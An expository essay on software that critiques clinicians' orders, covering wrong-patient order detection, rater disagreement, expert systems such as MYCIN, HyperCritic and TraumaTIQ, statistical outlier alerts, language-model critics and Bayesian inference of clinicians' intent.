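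A clinician might cancel a duplicate order and then, by coincidence, order the same thing for the next patient. This looks the same as correcting a wrong-patient order, so interviewers telephoned clinicians soon after the event to ask what had happened. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders.

Adelman and colleagues used this method to estimate that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians had placed such an order, and one in 37 inpatients had received an order meant for someone else. Voluntary reports had previously suggested about nine such orders a year in an average hospital.

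Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that, based on the interviews, interruptions explained 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders, while clicking on the neighbouring name in a list explained only 10.6%. Earlier focus groups and surveys had attributed the errors to these misclicks.

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomized trial of two ways to prevent these slips, covering 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Clinicians in one group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. Those in a second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. A control group ordered as usual.

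| Check before ordering | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no check | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One click to confirm identity | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Typing initials, sex and age | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

The click reduced the odds by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%. Typing probably works better because a clinician can click without reading, but can hardly type a patient's age without looking for it. Neither check required the software to identify the intended patient, since both only prompted clinicians to compare the open record with the patient they had in mind.

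Clinicians had to complete a check before every ordering session, though almost all sessions were for the right patient. At the 2009 rate, a 40% reduction would prevent one wrong-patient order for roughly every 4,300 orders placed. A method that didn't interrupt clinicians would be preferable if it worked as well. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined about 2.6 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph. The study was observational, so other differences between patients with and without photographs may have contributed to the result.

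Retract-and-reorder counts only the errors that clinicians catch themselves, so it works much better for slips than for mistakes. Norman observed that people catch many slips as they happen, but a doctor who still believes in a mistaken plan has no reason to cancel the order ten minutes later.

Spector and colleagues extend the method to orders that a clinician cancels and re-enters for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose, route or frequency. Some of these changes correct errors, and others are choices. A change from 3 units of insulin to 30 is almost certainly a correction, but a change from 29 to 30 may only reflect what the pharmacy has in stock. A new laboratory result between the two orders may also have prompted the change. Two clinicians therefore independently use the interview and the order details to classify each event, a third settles disagreements, and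 doubtful events count as non-errors. In a preliminary analysis of orders re-entered with a different frequency, 130 of 151 events were errors.

### Four harder cases

Most plans don't come with a cancelled order that shows what the clinician wanted. For example, a woman with advanced cancer has a few weeks to live and also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Guidelines generally recommend an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, for people at such risk, but her doctor has not prescribed one. Under the test, the assistant should not flag this, because the doctor's aim is her comfort, and the drug would raise her risk of bleeding when she will probably not live long enough to benefit from it. A fixed rule would produce an alert anyway. If she were still taking an anticoagulant prescribed years earlier, the same aim might justify a flag against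 continuing it, because her doctors may not have reconsidered the prescription after her outlook changed.

A patient's refusal changes what the plan can achieve. Suppose a man with pneumonia needs hospital care, understands the danger and insists on going home. The clinician prescribes tablets and arranges to see him the next morning. A comment that he should be in hospital would be correct but useless, because the aim is now the best treatment he will accept. A flag would be appropriate if the tablets interacted with his other drugs, if nobody had arranged the follow-up, or if his refusal rested on a false belief, such as that admission would cost him money when his insurance covers it.

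The test's result is less comfortable when a clinician prescribes an antibiotic to satisfy a parent. The clinician knows that the child has a viral cold and that the drug won't help, but wants the parent to go home content, and the prescription may well achieve that. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received drugs that a physician rater judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Korom and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, so it does not prove that the prescriptions kept patients from going elsewhere, but they suggest that patients' sense of whether they got the medicine they needed played a part.

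If the test is taken literally, the assistant would not flag this antibiotic. That is hard to accept, because the child risks side effects for no benefit and unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant, which harms other people. One solution is to consider why the clinician wants to please the parent. Part of the reason is to look after the child, and the drug does nothing for the child. This works for most clinicians, but it would be dishonest to assume that they all secretly share the designer's priorities. It seems better to admit that clinicians have duties to the patient regardless of what they want, and that a flag may appeal to those duties. It may also help to ask what the parent wants, since the clinician could be wrong about that. Some parents who seem to be asking for antibiotics may want reassurance that the illness isn't serious.

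The aim can also be wrong because the diagnosis is wrong. Reason describes a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis, an infection around the brain that can kill within hours. The doctor might recommend rest, fluids and something for the fever, all of which fit a diagnosis of flu. Reason classes this as a mistake in which the doctor applies a normally good rule and fails to notice signs that it doesn't apply. When information is incomplete, people tend to fall back on a frequent and familiar answer, which during a flu epidemic is flu.

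The test catches this error, because the plan rests on a false premise, but only if the software checks the diagnosis against the findings. If it checked only the treatment, it would find nothing wrong. It would have to notice a stiff neck that flu does not explain, or that nobody had examined the neck. It would then be judging the plan against the larger aim of finding out what is wrong with the child rather than the immediate aim of treating flu. The doctor would almost certainly accept that larger aim, so this flag is easier to defend than the one against the parent's antibiotic.

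### Is every flag a judgement in disguise?

A sceptic could object that the distinction between errors and choices is a polite pretence, because flagging metronidazole amounts to saying that the clinician should not have prescribed it. Somebody also chose the standard behind the flag and decided that this departure from it was worth an interruption. Silverman and Wenig openly make that decision part of the critic's job. The standard consists of steps "widely believed to be proper", which may not have been proved to be so, and they accept that experts can ignore some of these steps and still perform well.

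A flag does contain a judgement, but the judgement can be about the plan rather than the person. James Reason warns against treating errors as a moral issue, since capable people make them too. "The stool test found no parasites" is also a different sort of judgement from "this treatment deserves 2 out of 5", because the clinician can check the first and answer it with a fact, at least as long as managers do not use the flags to rank clinicians.

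The objection has more force against thresholds, as Penda's rating scale for tests shows. Physician raters were to give 3 out of 5 for an unjustified test and 2 for leaving out a potentially helpful one, and only scores of 1 or 2 counted as errors. Leaving out a throat swab that might have helped was therefore an error, while ordering an unnecessary blood test was not. This is a reasonable choice if missed illness is the main worry, but a patient paying cash for each test might draw the line elsewhere. Every definition of error involves a decision like this, but designers can at least publish their thresholds and let the clinicians who receive the flags dispute them.

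### How little physicians agree

If the line between error and choice were easy to see, trained physicians reading the same record would mostly agree on where it is. Korom and colleagues had two physicians independently rate each of 1,387 visits from their sample of 5,666 Penda visits. The panel's 108 physicians had video training, reference examples for every score and regular chances to ask questions.

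The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *A* is the share of visits on which two raters agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives kappa for whether a visit contained an error, both between two physicians and between a physician and each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models rated the visits with the same instructions.

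| Part of the visit | Two physicians | GPT-4.1 and a physician | o3 and a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Tests | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits, so two of them would agree about 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time, so in roughly four visits out of ten, one physician saw a clinically meaningful treatment error and the other did not.

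Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-off between scores of 2 and 3. But the two treatment scores differed by two points or more in 33% of visits. Most of the raters also worked outside Kenya and may have had different ideas of normal practice.

Missing information probably contributes as well. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied cases in which physicians judged whether a chatbot's answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. They disagreed on 28.0% when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. This fits the part of the test about missing facts, because supplying the fact may settle whether a plan is an error. However, these categories accounted for only about 3% of the variation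 in disagreement.

Low agreement limits what anyone can learn by scoring a system against such labels. Suppose, to simplify, that every visit has one right answer and that each physician finds it with the same probability *a*, independently of the others. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.61,

which makes *a* about 0.74. A perfect system would then match a single physician's labels only 74% of the time and would appear to be wrong in a quarter of visits. Random mislabelling at this rate would also shrink a real difference in error rates between two groups of clinicians to about half its size. If some visits have no single right answer because the raters' values differ, even the idea of a perfect score makes no sense.

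The models mostly agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with one another, most clearly on treatment. This may be partly because the models judged well, but it may also be because they were more consistent. A rater that applies one standard consistently will tend to match inconsistent raters more often than they match each other. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that greater consistency explains a similar result for a panel of language models.

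A model trained on one physician's label per visit learns, at best, how likely a typical physician is to object. A plan that nine in ten physicians would reject is a good candidate for a flag, while one that splits them evenly may be a legitimate choice. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full spread of opinions, because reducing each label to "error" or "no error" discards this information. Keeping the spread requires more raters than most projects pay for, and only a quarter of the rated Penda visits had at least two.

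More raters would still be judging from the note alone, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong about a reason that nobody wrote down. Penda's raters, for example, could not ask why a clinician had chosen an injection. Developers of a flagging tool could telephone clinicians within hours, as Adelman's interviewers did, to ask about a sample of visits. They could then record whether the clinician, after seeing the problem, agreed that the plan had missed its aim. Some clinicians would defend a bad plan and others would too readily agree that theirs was wrong, so these answers would only supplement the physicians' ratings.

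## How a system represents the reasoning behind a plan

A critic compares a plan with the clinician's aim to determine whether to flag it, so it needs some representation of how the clinician arrived at the plan. This representation has to include the findings, the hypotheses about what is causing them, the clinician's aims, the actions meant to achieve those aims, and the reasons why each of these supports the next.

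For the toddler with diarrhoea, the findings led to a hypothesis of gastroenteritis. One aim was presumably to keep the child hydrated, which rehydration solution does. Metronidazole needs its own chain of reasoning. The order would look the same in the chart whether the clinician wanted to kill a suspected parasite or reassure a worried mother. The clear stool test contradicts the suspicion of a parasite but has no bearing on the aim of reassuring the mother.

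*Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) described the critic's task as building a model of a model. The doctor has a mental model of the patient, and the critic has to reconstruct it from the record. This is difficult because doctors mostly write down what they did, not why. Records rarely state that a drug was prescribed for high blood pressure, for example, or that a blood test was ordered to exclude a particular disease.

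Designers have tried to represent the reasoning behind a plan by writing medical reasoning down by hand, by learning from old records what clinicians usually do, and by giving the clinician's whole note to a language model.

### Separating strategy from facts

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, applied several hundred if-then rules to give advice on treating serious infections. One rule was roughly that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is at least 17 and an alcoholic, and the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, then pneumococcus is a likely cause.

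The rule is sound, but it leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. The clause about age is there only to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The order of the clauses follows a strategy of establishing first that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial. MYCIN recorded neither point, which became a problem when its developers wanted to use the rules for teaching, because a student could learn the rule without learning how a doctor comes to think of meningitis.

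*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) split such rules into parts and stored the parts separately. A hierarchy recorded which diseases were special cases of others. Causal rules linked symptoms to bodily states and then to diseases. Trigger rules made the system consider a disease when certain findings appeared, such as meningitis when a patient had a stiff neck and a headache. Higher-level "meta-rules" described how to diagnose without mentioning any disease. For example, when two diseases under consideration differed in some feature, such as how long they last, one meta-rule had the system ask a question that would tell them apart.

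The program updated a list of possible diagnoses as a user typed in answers. In a sample run, the patient was a four-year-old boy with double vision. The program classed this as a neurological sign and added meningitis to the list, with a certainty of 0.7 on a scale where 1 is certain. It then asked how many days the boy had shown such signs. The answer, 13, raised the certainty of chronic meningitis by 0.3 and lowered that of acute meningitis by the same amount.

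Because the strategy was explicit, the program could explain how each question served the overall diagnosis. The same structure could in principle help interpret someone else's questions. A student who asks how long the symptoms have lasted may be trying to separate acute from chronic disease, and a program with a meta-rule for that distinction could label the student's aim. But NEOMYCIN represented how a good diagnostician reasons in general, and working out how a particular clinician had reasoned about one patient was a further step.

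### HyperCritic and the Dutch general practitioners

HyperCritic, which van der Lei built in Rotterdam, attempted a version of that step for high blood pressure. It used only the electronic record that a general practitioner (GP) had already kept, and had no way to get more information from the doctor.

The program first translated the record into standard terms and marked which of them were guesses. For example, if the record showed a prescription for ibuprofen, the program listed pain in the muscles or joints as "likely" rather than "present". It then compared the prescriptions at each visit with earlier ones to infer what the doctor had done. If one drug disappeared and another appeared, it inferred that the doctor had replaced the first with the second. Each action triggered one or more of four kinds of check, which used a separate store of facts about drugs.

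| Check | What the program looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A missing step that should come before the action | No cholesterol test before starting drug treatment |
| Selection | A reason why the action may be a poor choice | A starting dose above the recommended range |
| Monitoring | A missing measurement that the treatment requires | No kidney test about four weeks after starting captopril |
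| Responding | A finding that calls for a reaction | A cough in a patient taking captopril |

The last two examples come from the record of a 47-year-old man. His doctor had started him on 25 mg a day of captopril, a drug that lowers blood pressure and can cause a tickling cough. Two months later the man was coughing, and the doctor tripled the dose and added a cough medicine. HyperCritic commented that the next dose should have been 50 mg and that nobody had checked the man's kidneys. It also suggested stopping captopril if the doctor believed the drug was causing the cough.

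The doctor had probably already considered the point in HyperCritic's comment, since the note recorded that the man's family had a similar cough, which points to a virus. HyperCritic missed this because it could not read free text. Van der Lei says the comment would have appeared even if the family's cough had been in a coded field, because the program could not determine whether one finding made another less relevant. The program got its name from commenting in such cases.

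To evaluate HyperCritic, eight physicians reviewed the records of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. Two were hospital specialists, three were GPs at academic institutes and three were ordinary GPs. Each wrote comments independently, then judged everyone's, including those that only HyperCritic had made. Six or more of the eight accepted 260 of the 468 comments. HyperCritic had produced 118 of these, or 45%. The panel clearly rejected only ten of HyperCritic's 169 comments.

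Most of what it missed was outside its territory. Of the 93 accepted comments about diagnosis that it failed to make, 80 concerned matters that van der Lei had never meant it to cover, and five depended on free text. He therefore made a second comparison without comments of those two sorts. For each reviewer he calculated an index of merit,

index = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of the comments approved by the majority that the reviewer also approved, and specificity is the share of those the majority rejected that the reviewer also rejected. HyperCritic scored 0.74 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.62. The physicians ranged from 0.30 to 0.56.

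That is an impressive result for a program of its time, but it shows only that HyperCritic commented much as a careful outsider would, not that it understood the treating doctor. The comparison covered only questions the program could handle, counted the program's own vote towards the majority, and treated the absence of a comment from it as a rejection. The reviewers also agreed with one another only weakly, with an overall kappa of 0.20, about as low as the figures for treatment at Penda, and all of them were judging from the record.

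### How far written-down reasoning reaches

DxCON, which critiqued doctors' imaging plans for patients with jaundice from a blocked bile duct, used a longer chain of inference. Swett, Rothschild and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Radiologic Workup* (1989) that the program kept the facts the doctor had entered separate from those it had inferred. In the case of an 87-year-old man, the doctor reported that an ultrasound scan had shown a widened bile duct and that a second test, a HIDA scan, had suggested a partial blockage, and then proposed an invasive examination. The program inferred from the two reports, among other things, that the ultrasound had been satisfactory and that something might be obstructing the duct. It concluded that the HIDA scan had added little, since the ultrasound had already shown the widening, and that the invasive examination was justified because the simpler tests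 had found a blockage but not its cause.

A doctor who disagrees with a critique like this can look for the faulty step. For example, the ultrasound may have been poor, which would make the HIDA scan sensible. The main attraction of explicit models is that people can inspect the links and correct wrong ones.

The drawback is that somebody has to write every link. In a chapter of van der Lei's thesis, he and Mark Musen, a medical computing researcher, point out that some relevant facts will always fall outside a program's model, such as "patient wants to be a bridesmaid tomorrow". A doctor might well change a treatment for that reason, but a program that can't represent the fact will process the case as usual, and its output won't show that the case was unusual.

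Experts also cannot simply dictate what they know. Musen and van der Lei cite a study in which plant pathologists gave rules for identifying soybean diseases. A computer then derived rules from cases the pathologists had diagnosed, and its rules were more accurate than theirs. This suggests learning from what clinicians do rather than from how they explain it.

### Learning what clinicians usually do

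The statistical approach starts from the probability that a clinician would take action *a* for a patient in state *x*, written P(*a*|*x*). If similar patients hardly ever receive that action, it may be an error. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, define an anomaly score,

Anom(*x*, *a*) = 1 − P(*a*|*x*),

so that an order which 2% of similar patients receive scores 0.98. Failing to order something also counts as an action. If 98% of similar patients receive a drug and this one does not, the omission scores 0.98 too.

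The researchers used data from 4,486 patients recovering from heart surgery at a Pittsburgh-area hospital. They cut each record at 8 a.m. each day and summarised everything up to that point as a list of numbers. For each blood test, these included the latest value, the lowest value and the slope between the last two measurements. For each drug, they showed whether the patient was on it and how long ago it was started or changed. The researchers trained a separate model for each test and each drug to find the boundary that best separated patients who received it from those who did not. To estimate the probability that a new patient would receive the test or drug, they checked how often earlier patients in the same position relative to the boundary had received it.

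An order that looks odd at first can make sense a day later, when new results arrive. The method therefore scores each action against the patient's state before it and again against the state a day later, and uses the lower score. Suppose a patient receives no heparin, a drug that prevents clots. The omission scores 0.97 against Monday's state but 0.60 against Tuesday's, after a blood count shows very few platelets. The alert score is 0.60, so no alert appears if the threshold is 0.95.

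Experts in critical care reviewed 222 of the alerts. The share they considered correct ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the strongest outliers. Unusual decisions were therefore linked to errors, but even among the most unusual decisions, about a third of the alerts were unhelpful.

The group then studied intensive care in general, using 24,658 admissions. In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* (2022), Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues looked only at omissions. They built models for 1,075 drugs and 222 laboratory tests, but only 156 of the drug models and 99 of the test models predicted well enough to use. They also capped alerts for each order in proportion to how often doctors placed it. At their setting of 5%, a drug ordered 40% of the time could set off an omission alert at most 2% of the time. Sixteen physicians reviewed 400 alerts and judged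 52% correct (66% for tests and 44% for drugs). The researchers estimated that a working system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. In a separate evaluation of 240 alerts, also based on 24,658 admissions, the share that clinicians judged correct ranged from 44% to 71%.

MedAware, a commercial product, applies the same idea to prescriptions. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017) asked whether its alerts might do more to prevent errors than existing ones. According to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review of such studies, 96 of the 126 alerts in that evaluation (76%) were valid when checked against patients' charts. Of the valid alerts, 56% were of high clinical value, 19% of medium value and 25% of less, so 57% of all the alerts were both valid and of at least medium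 value. A later evaluation, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, the American government's patient-safety site, found that about 80% of alerts were valid and that the hospital's existing software would not have generated 68% of them, so the method was catching things for which nobody had written a rule.

MedAware also ran live for 16 months on one hospital ward, where it raised an alert for 0.4% of drug orders. The ward's staff judged 85% of the alerts valid, and 43% led to a change in the patient's orders. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* compares these figures with those for the ward's older system, where only 16% of alerts were clinically relevant and about 5% led to any change. Sixty percent of MedAware's alerts came after the drug had been dispensed, because a change in the patient's condition had made a reasonable prescription risky, so a check made only at the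 time of prescribing would have missed them.

The share of valid alerts makes a system look better than it is, because it leaves out the errors that set off no alert. The same review describes another model that found only 26% of atypical drug orders, and only 35% of the orders it flagged were atypical.

### Why unusual and wrong are different things

The weakness of the method is visible in the arithmetic. Every order for a given sort of patient is either an error or sound, so

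P(*a*|*x*) = P(*a* and error|*x*) + P(*a* and sound|*x*).

The score uses only an order's total probability, so two orders that each have a probability of 2% both score 0.98. One could be a tenfold overdose caused by a typing error, and the other could be the right treatment for a rare disease that a specialist has recognised. *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach* (2022) acknowledges that unusual management "may be intended and justified".

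The reverse case, in which the usual practice is wrong, is worse for patients. If 40% of toddlers with simple diarrhoea leave a clinic with an antibiotic, an antibiotic for the next one scores 0.60 and is not flagged. If 97% do, a clinician who prescribes only rehydration solution and zinc is the outlier, and an omission alert would prompt that clinician to add the antibiotic. A model of usual practice is therefore good at detecting accidental errors but poor at detecting habitual ones.

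A system that represents only findings and actions does not, strictly speaking, represent the reasoning between them. It can report that an order is surprising, but the clinician has to work out whether the diagnosis, the aim or the choice of drug made it surprising.

### Giving the whole note to a language model

A language model such as the one in AI Consult does not need coded fields or a separate model for each drug. Unlike HyperCritic, it could use the remark about family in the record of the man with the cough.

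MEDEC, a benchmark that Ben Abacha and colleagues released at the end of 2024, tests how well language models find errors in clinical notes. It contains 3,848 clinical texts, of which 488 are notes from three American hospital systems. Some texts are correct, and others contain one wrong statement about the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug or organism causing an infection. A model has to decide whether a text contains an error and, if so, identify the sentence and correct it. The best models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well, but two doctors did better on the same task. Those models are now two years old, so the result is weak evidence about how current models compare with doctors.

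A high score on MEDEC would not show whether a model can follow a clinician's reasoning. The benchmark uses deliberately inserted errors, so no clinician had a reason for writing them. A model can succeed by working out what the sentence should have been and noticing the difference. This skill is valuable, but it is closer to making good recommendations than to following a clinician's reasoning.

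A language model may have to infer a clinician's reasoning when the note doesn't state it. Asked why the clinician gave the toddler metronidazole, it might answer that the drug was meant to cover a possible infection with giardia, a common gut parasite. That is a sensible reason, and the clinician may have had it, but the clinician may also prescribe metronidazole for all diarrhoea and never have considered a parasite. In fluent prose, a reason taken from the note looks the same as one the model has made up to fit. DxCON kept the two separate, though clumsily, by listing stated and inferred facts apart. A designer could require a language model to make the same distinction by quoting the words in the note that support each reason, or writing "no reason recorded" if there are none.

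### The metronidazole prescription under each method

A critic built like HyperCritic, but with facts about childhood diarrhoea instead of blood pressure, would check the dose of metronidazole, look for contraindications and probably find nothing. The only thing wrong with this prescription is that the record shows no reason for it. Van der Lei deliberately prevented his program from objecting to a test for that reason alone, since the doctor might have had a reason that wasn't recorded. A programmer who foresaw this error could add a rule against giving metronidazole when the microscope shows no parasites, provided that the laboratory result were in a coded field.

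The statistical model would also raise no flag in any clinic where the habit is common. The language model in AI Consult did catch the error.

If the clinician had instead typed ten times the intended dose, the statistical model would be most effective, provided that it covered doses as well as drugs, because almost no child receives that much. The explicit critic would also catch the error, as long as it had a dose range for a child of 11.5 kg. A language model would probably catch it too, but it would have to do the calculation correctly every time, which the other two are built to do. The older methods are therefore dependable for slips in numbers and take little computing power, while language models have a clear advantage in catching mistakes in a chain of reasoning written as free text.

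None of the three would do well if the clinician had a good reason but didn't state it. The explicit critic and the statistical model would at least not attribute a reason to the clinician, whereas the language model might attribute a bad one and then criticise it.

### Testing whether a model has captured the reasoning

A system can give good answers without reasoning as clinicians do. Van der Lei recalls that when eight specialists judged treatments for meningitis, they found MYCIN's acceptable in 65% of cases and their colleagues' in 43% to 63%. Yet Clancey and Letsinger note that experts who worked through the same cases did not organise or use their knowledge as the program did. The experts jumped to a few likely diagnoses and asked focused questions, while MYCIN searched exhaustively.

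Before evaluating HyperCritic, van der Lei and two colleagues gave a hospital specialist the records of five patients with high blood pressure, all treated by one GP. The specialist made 48 comments. They asked the GP to judge the comments, and the GP considered 25 relevant, 11 partly relevant and 12 irrelevant. The GP's most common objection, raised ten times, was that the specialist had misunderstood what the GP was trying to do. In one case, the specialist called some blood tests unnecessary, but the patient had asked for them because a relative with high blood pressure had recently died of a rare disease and she was afraid of having it too.

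Three other GPs read the same records and comments without detecting these misunderstandings. They rejected some comments, mainly because they disagreed with the medicine or would have applied it differently. This is a small study of one doctor's patients, but it shows how easily an outside panel, like the one that evaluated HyperCritic, can miss a reason that nobody wrote down. The treating clinician should preferably write down the reasons before seeing the system's version, since a plausible suggestion is easy to adopt as one's own.

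Even a clinician's own account of their reasoning may be wrong. Musen and van der Lei cite a study in which stockbrokers rated how much various features of an investment influenced their decisions. The ratings matched the brokers' actual decisions poorly, and doctors may be no better at judging what influences theirs.

A stronger test would therefore check whether the system can predict how clinicians respond to new information. Suppose two clinicians both prescribed metronidazole, one because of a suspected parasite and the other to satisfy the mother. If they learn that a second, more sensitive stool test is also negative, the first should drop the drug, while the second may keep it. If they learn instead that the mother would rather avoid antibiotics, the reverse should happen. A system that has captured their reasoning should predict how each will respond, whereas one that has only learned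 how often clinicians prescribe metronidazole would make the same prediction for both. The test needs pairs like this, in which clinicians give the same order for different reasons. Van der Lei mentions a natural example, a beta-blocker given to an anxious patient with high blood pressure, since the drug can treat either condition.

Researchers could run a similar check on a language model by editing the note. If the model says the doctor blamed the cough on a virus, they could delete the remark about the family, which is the only evidence for that explanation, and ask again. If the model gives the same explanation, its answer did not depend on that evidence.

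All of this is laborious because the record leaves out many of the reasons that clinicians could write down. In the 1960s the American physician Lawrence Weed proposed a "problem-oriented" record, in which each order is attached to the problem it is meant to treat. Such a record would show whether the beta-blocker was for blood pressure or anxiety. The software used by the Dutch GPs supported such records but did not require them. Attaching every order to a problem takes time, and the record still wouldn't show that a patient is frightened because a relative has died.

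## How a system infers what a clinician meant

Clinicians can leave a lot out of their notes because colleagues usually infer the rest correctly. "MS 2 mg" in the chart of a man with a broken hip means morphine sulfate, a painkiller. For a pregnant woman with dangerously high blood pressure, "MS" may mean magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures, and in a neurologist's letter it usually means multiple sclerosis. American hospital accreditors tell clinicians to write out either drug's name in full, because a wrong guess can do serious harm.

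Other phrases are ambiguous in less obvious ways. In an American note, "rule out embolism" means the doctor suspects a blood clot and wants a test for it. A program that searches notes for the names of diseases might wrongly record the embolism as diagnosed or as already excluded. "No anticoagulation" could be an instruction not to give an anticoagulant or a remark that the patient isn't taking one.

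Intent inference means working out the aim behind a statement or order from its context. A program has to determine what the words refer to, what the action is for, and whether an omission was deliberate, using different evidence for each. The dose alone can show that "MS 2 mg" means morphine sulfate, since doctors give magnesium sulfate in grams. Determining whether the morphine is for pain or for a dying patient's breathlessness requires looking at the patient's condition and the other orders. Omissions are the hardest to interpret, because a clinician who decided against a drug and one who never thought of it may leave identical charts.

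### Grice on what people leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people convey more than their words literally mean. He thought of conversation as cooperative. Listeners assume that a speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives them as much information as they need and no more. If a remark taken literally would break one of these expectations, listeners look for a further meaning that would make it cooperative. Grice called this meaning an implicature.

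Suppose a doctor writes, "Atrial fibrillation. No anticoagulation. Brain haemorrhage in March." Nothing in the text connects the last two sentences, but a colleague will assume that the haemorrhage is the reason for withholding the drug, because it would be odd to mention it there otherwise. The colleague will also assume that "no anticoagulation" records a decision, since doctors don't list every drug a patient isn't taking.

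A speaker can imply something and then cancel the implication without contradicting themselves. If the doctor's next line is "discuss starting next week", whether to start is still undecided. A program should therefore treat what a note implies as probable, and drop it if other evidence cancels it.

Grice's account also assumes that the speaker wants the audience to understand. This is roughly true of a note, which the doctor writes for colleagues, but much less true of an order, since a surgeon who orders a scan is trying to get the scan rather than explain why it's needed. Gertner uses the term "keyhole recognition" for working out the plan of somebody who isn't trying to make it clear. Some text in a record isn't written by the clinician at all. If a template puts "no anticoagulation" in every new note until somebody changes it, the phrase implies nothing about what the doctor decided.

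### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these clues:

P(intent | statement, context) ∝ P(statement | intent, context) × P(intent | context).

The last term, the prior, is how probable the intent was before anyone read the statement. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the statement would be if the clinician had that intent. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a program multiplies these terms for each possible intent and then scales the results to add up to 1.

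In a simplified example with invented numbers, a man with atrial fibrillation has a note containing the words "no anticoagulation". Either his doctor decided against the drug, or nobody has considered it and the note only records that he takes none. From the diagnosis and the phrase, the program estimates a probability of 0.3 for an oversight and 0.7 for a deliberate decision.

The program then finds a recent brain haemorrhage in the chart, which is a common reason to withhold an anticoagulant. It can apply Bayes' rule again, with 0.3 as the new prior and the haemorrhage as the new evidence. Suppose that 5% of the patients whose doctors overlooked the drug have a recent haemorrhage in their charts, compared with 50% of those whose doctors withheld it on purpose. Then

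P(oversight) = (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.015 / 0.365,

or about 4%. What matters is that the haemorrhage is ten times as common among deliberate omissions. If the program had begun with an 80% probability of oversight, the same evidence would have lowered it to 29%.

Now suppose the program fetched the record of another patient with a similar name, and the haemorrhage is theirs. If the doctor never saw that record, the haemorrhage can't have influenced the doctor's thinking, and the probability of an oversight goes back to 30%.

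But perhaps a clerk filed the other patient's scan report in this man's chart, and his doctor read it. The estimate of 4% is still reasonable, because the doctor probably withheld the drug deliberately. But the plan is an error, because it is based on a haemorrhage this man never had and leaves him at risk of a stroke. Under the test that separates errors from choices, it should be flagged. A program that looked only for oversights would miss this error, so the program must also check the facts the clinician relied on.

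Measured probabilities are hard to get. The researchers who telephoned clinicians about cancelled orders measured one, but few other patterns in medical records have been studied this way, so a designer would usually have to estimate the probabilities or do without them.

### How TraumaTIQ interpreted a surgeon's orders

TraumaTIQ, the critic that Gertner built on top of the planner TraumAID, was designed for the room where a hospital team first treats badly injured patients. A nurse would type findings, test results and orders into a computer as the team worked. The surgeon would not explain the orders. Scans and operations need equipment or another room, so there would usually be a short time in which a comment could still change the plan.

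TraumAID stored its knowledge as goals, procedures and actions. The goal of ruling out a kidney injury, for example, led to a procedure for getting a CT scan, which in turn included the scan itself. TraumAID followed these links from goals to actions to make its own plan, and TraumaTIQ followed them backwards to interpret the surgeon's. Gertner and Webber (1996), in *Reasoning about plans for effective communication of decision support*, describe the method, which in outline handled each order as follows:

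1. List every goal that the ordered action could serve, and the procedure that would connect the two.
2. Sort the goals by relevance and keep only the most relevant group. The best explanation is a goal that TraumAID is itself pursuing. After that come goals that may soon arise, such as treating a fractured rib while a test for one is under way, then goals that the team has already dealt with or ruled out, and finally everything else.
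3. If several goals are possible and all of them are irrelevant, record the order without a goal and stop.
4. Otherwise, compare the procedures. Prefer one whose actions the surgeon has ordered in full, then one ordered in part, then one in TraumAID's own plan.
5. Add the remaining explanations to the model of the surgeon's plan. Keep more than one if they tie, since a single X-ray can look for several injuries.

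Sorting by relevance gave the surgeon what Gertner and Webber call the "benefit of the doubt". They assumed that a trained surgeon was more likely to pursue a sensible goal in a second-best way than to pursue the wrong goal. If an order served two relevant goals, TraumaTIQ did not have to choose between them. It treated both as intended, because the patient would be equally well served either way.

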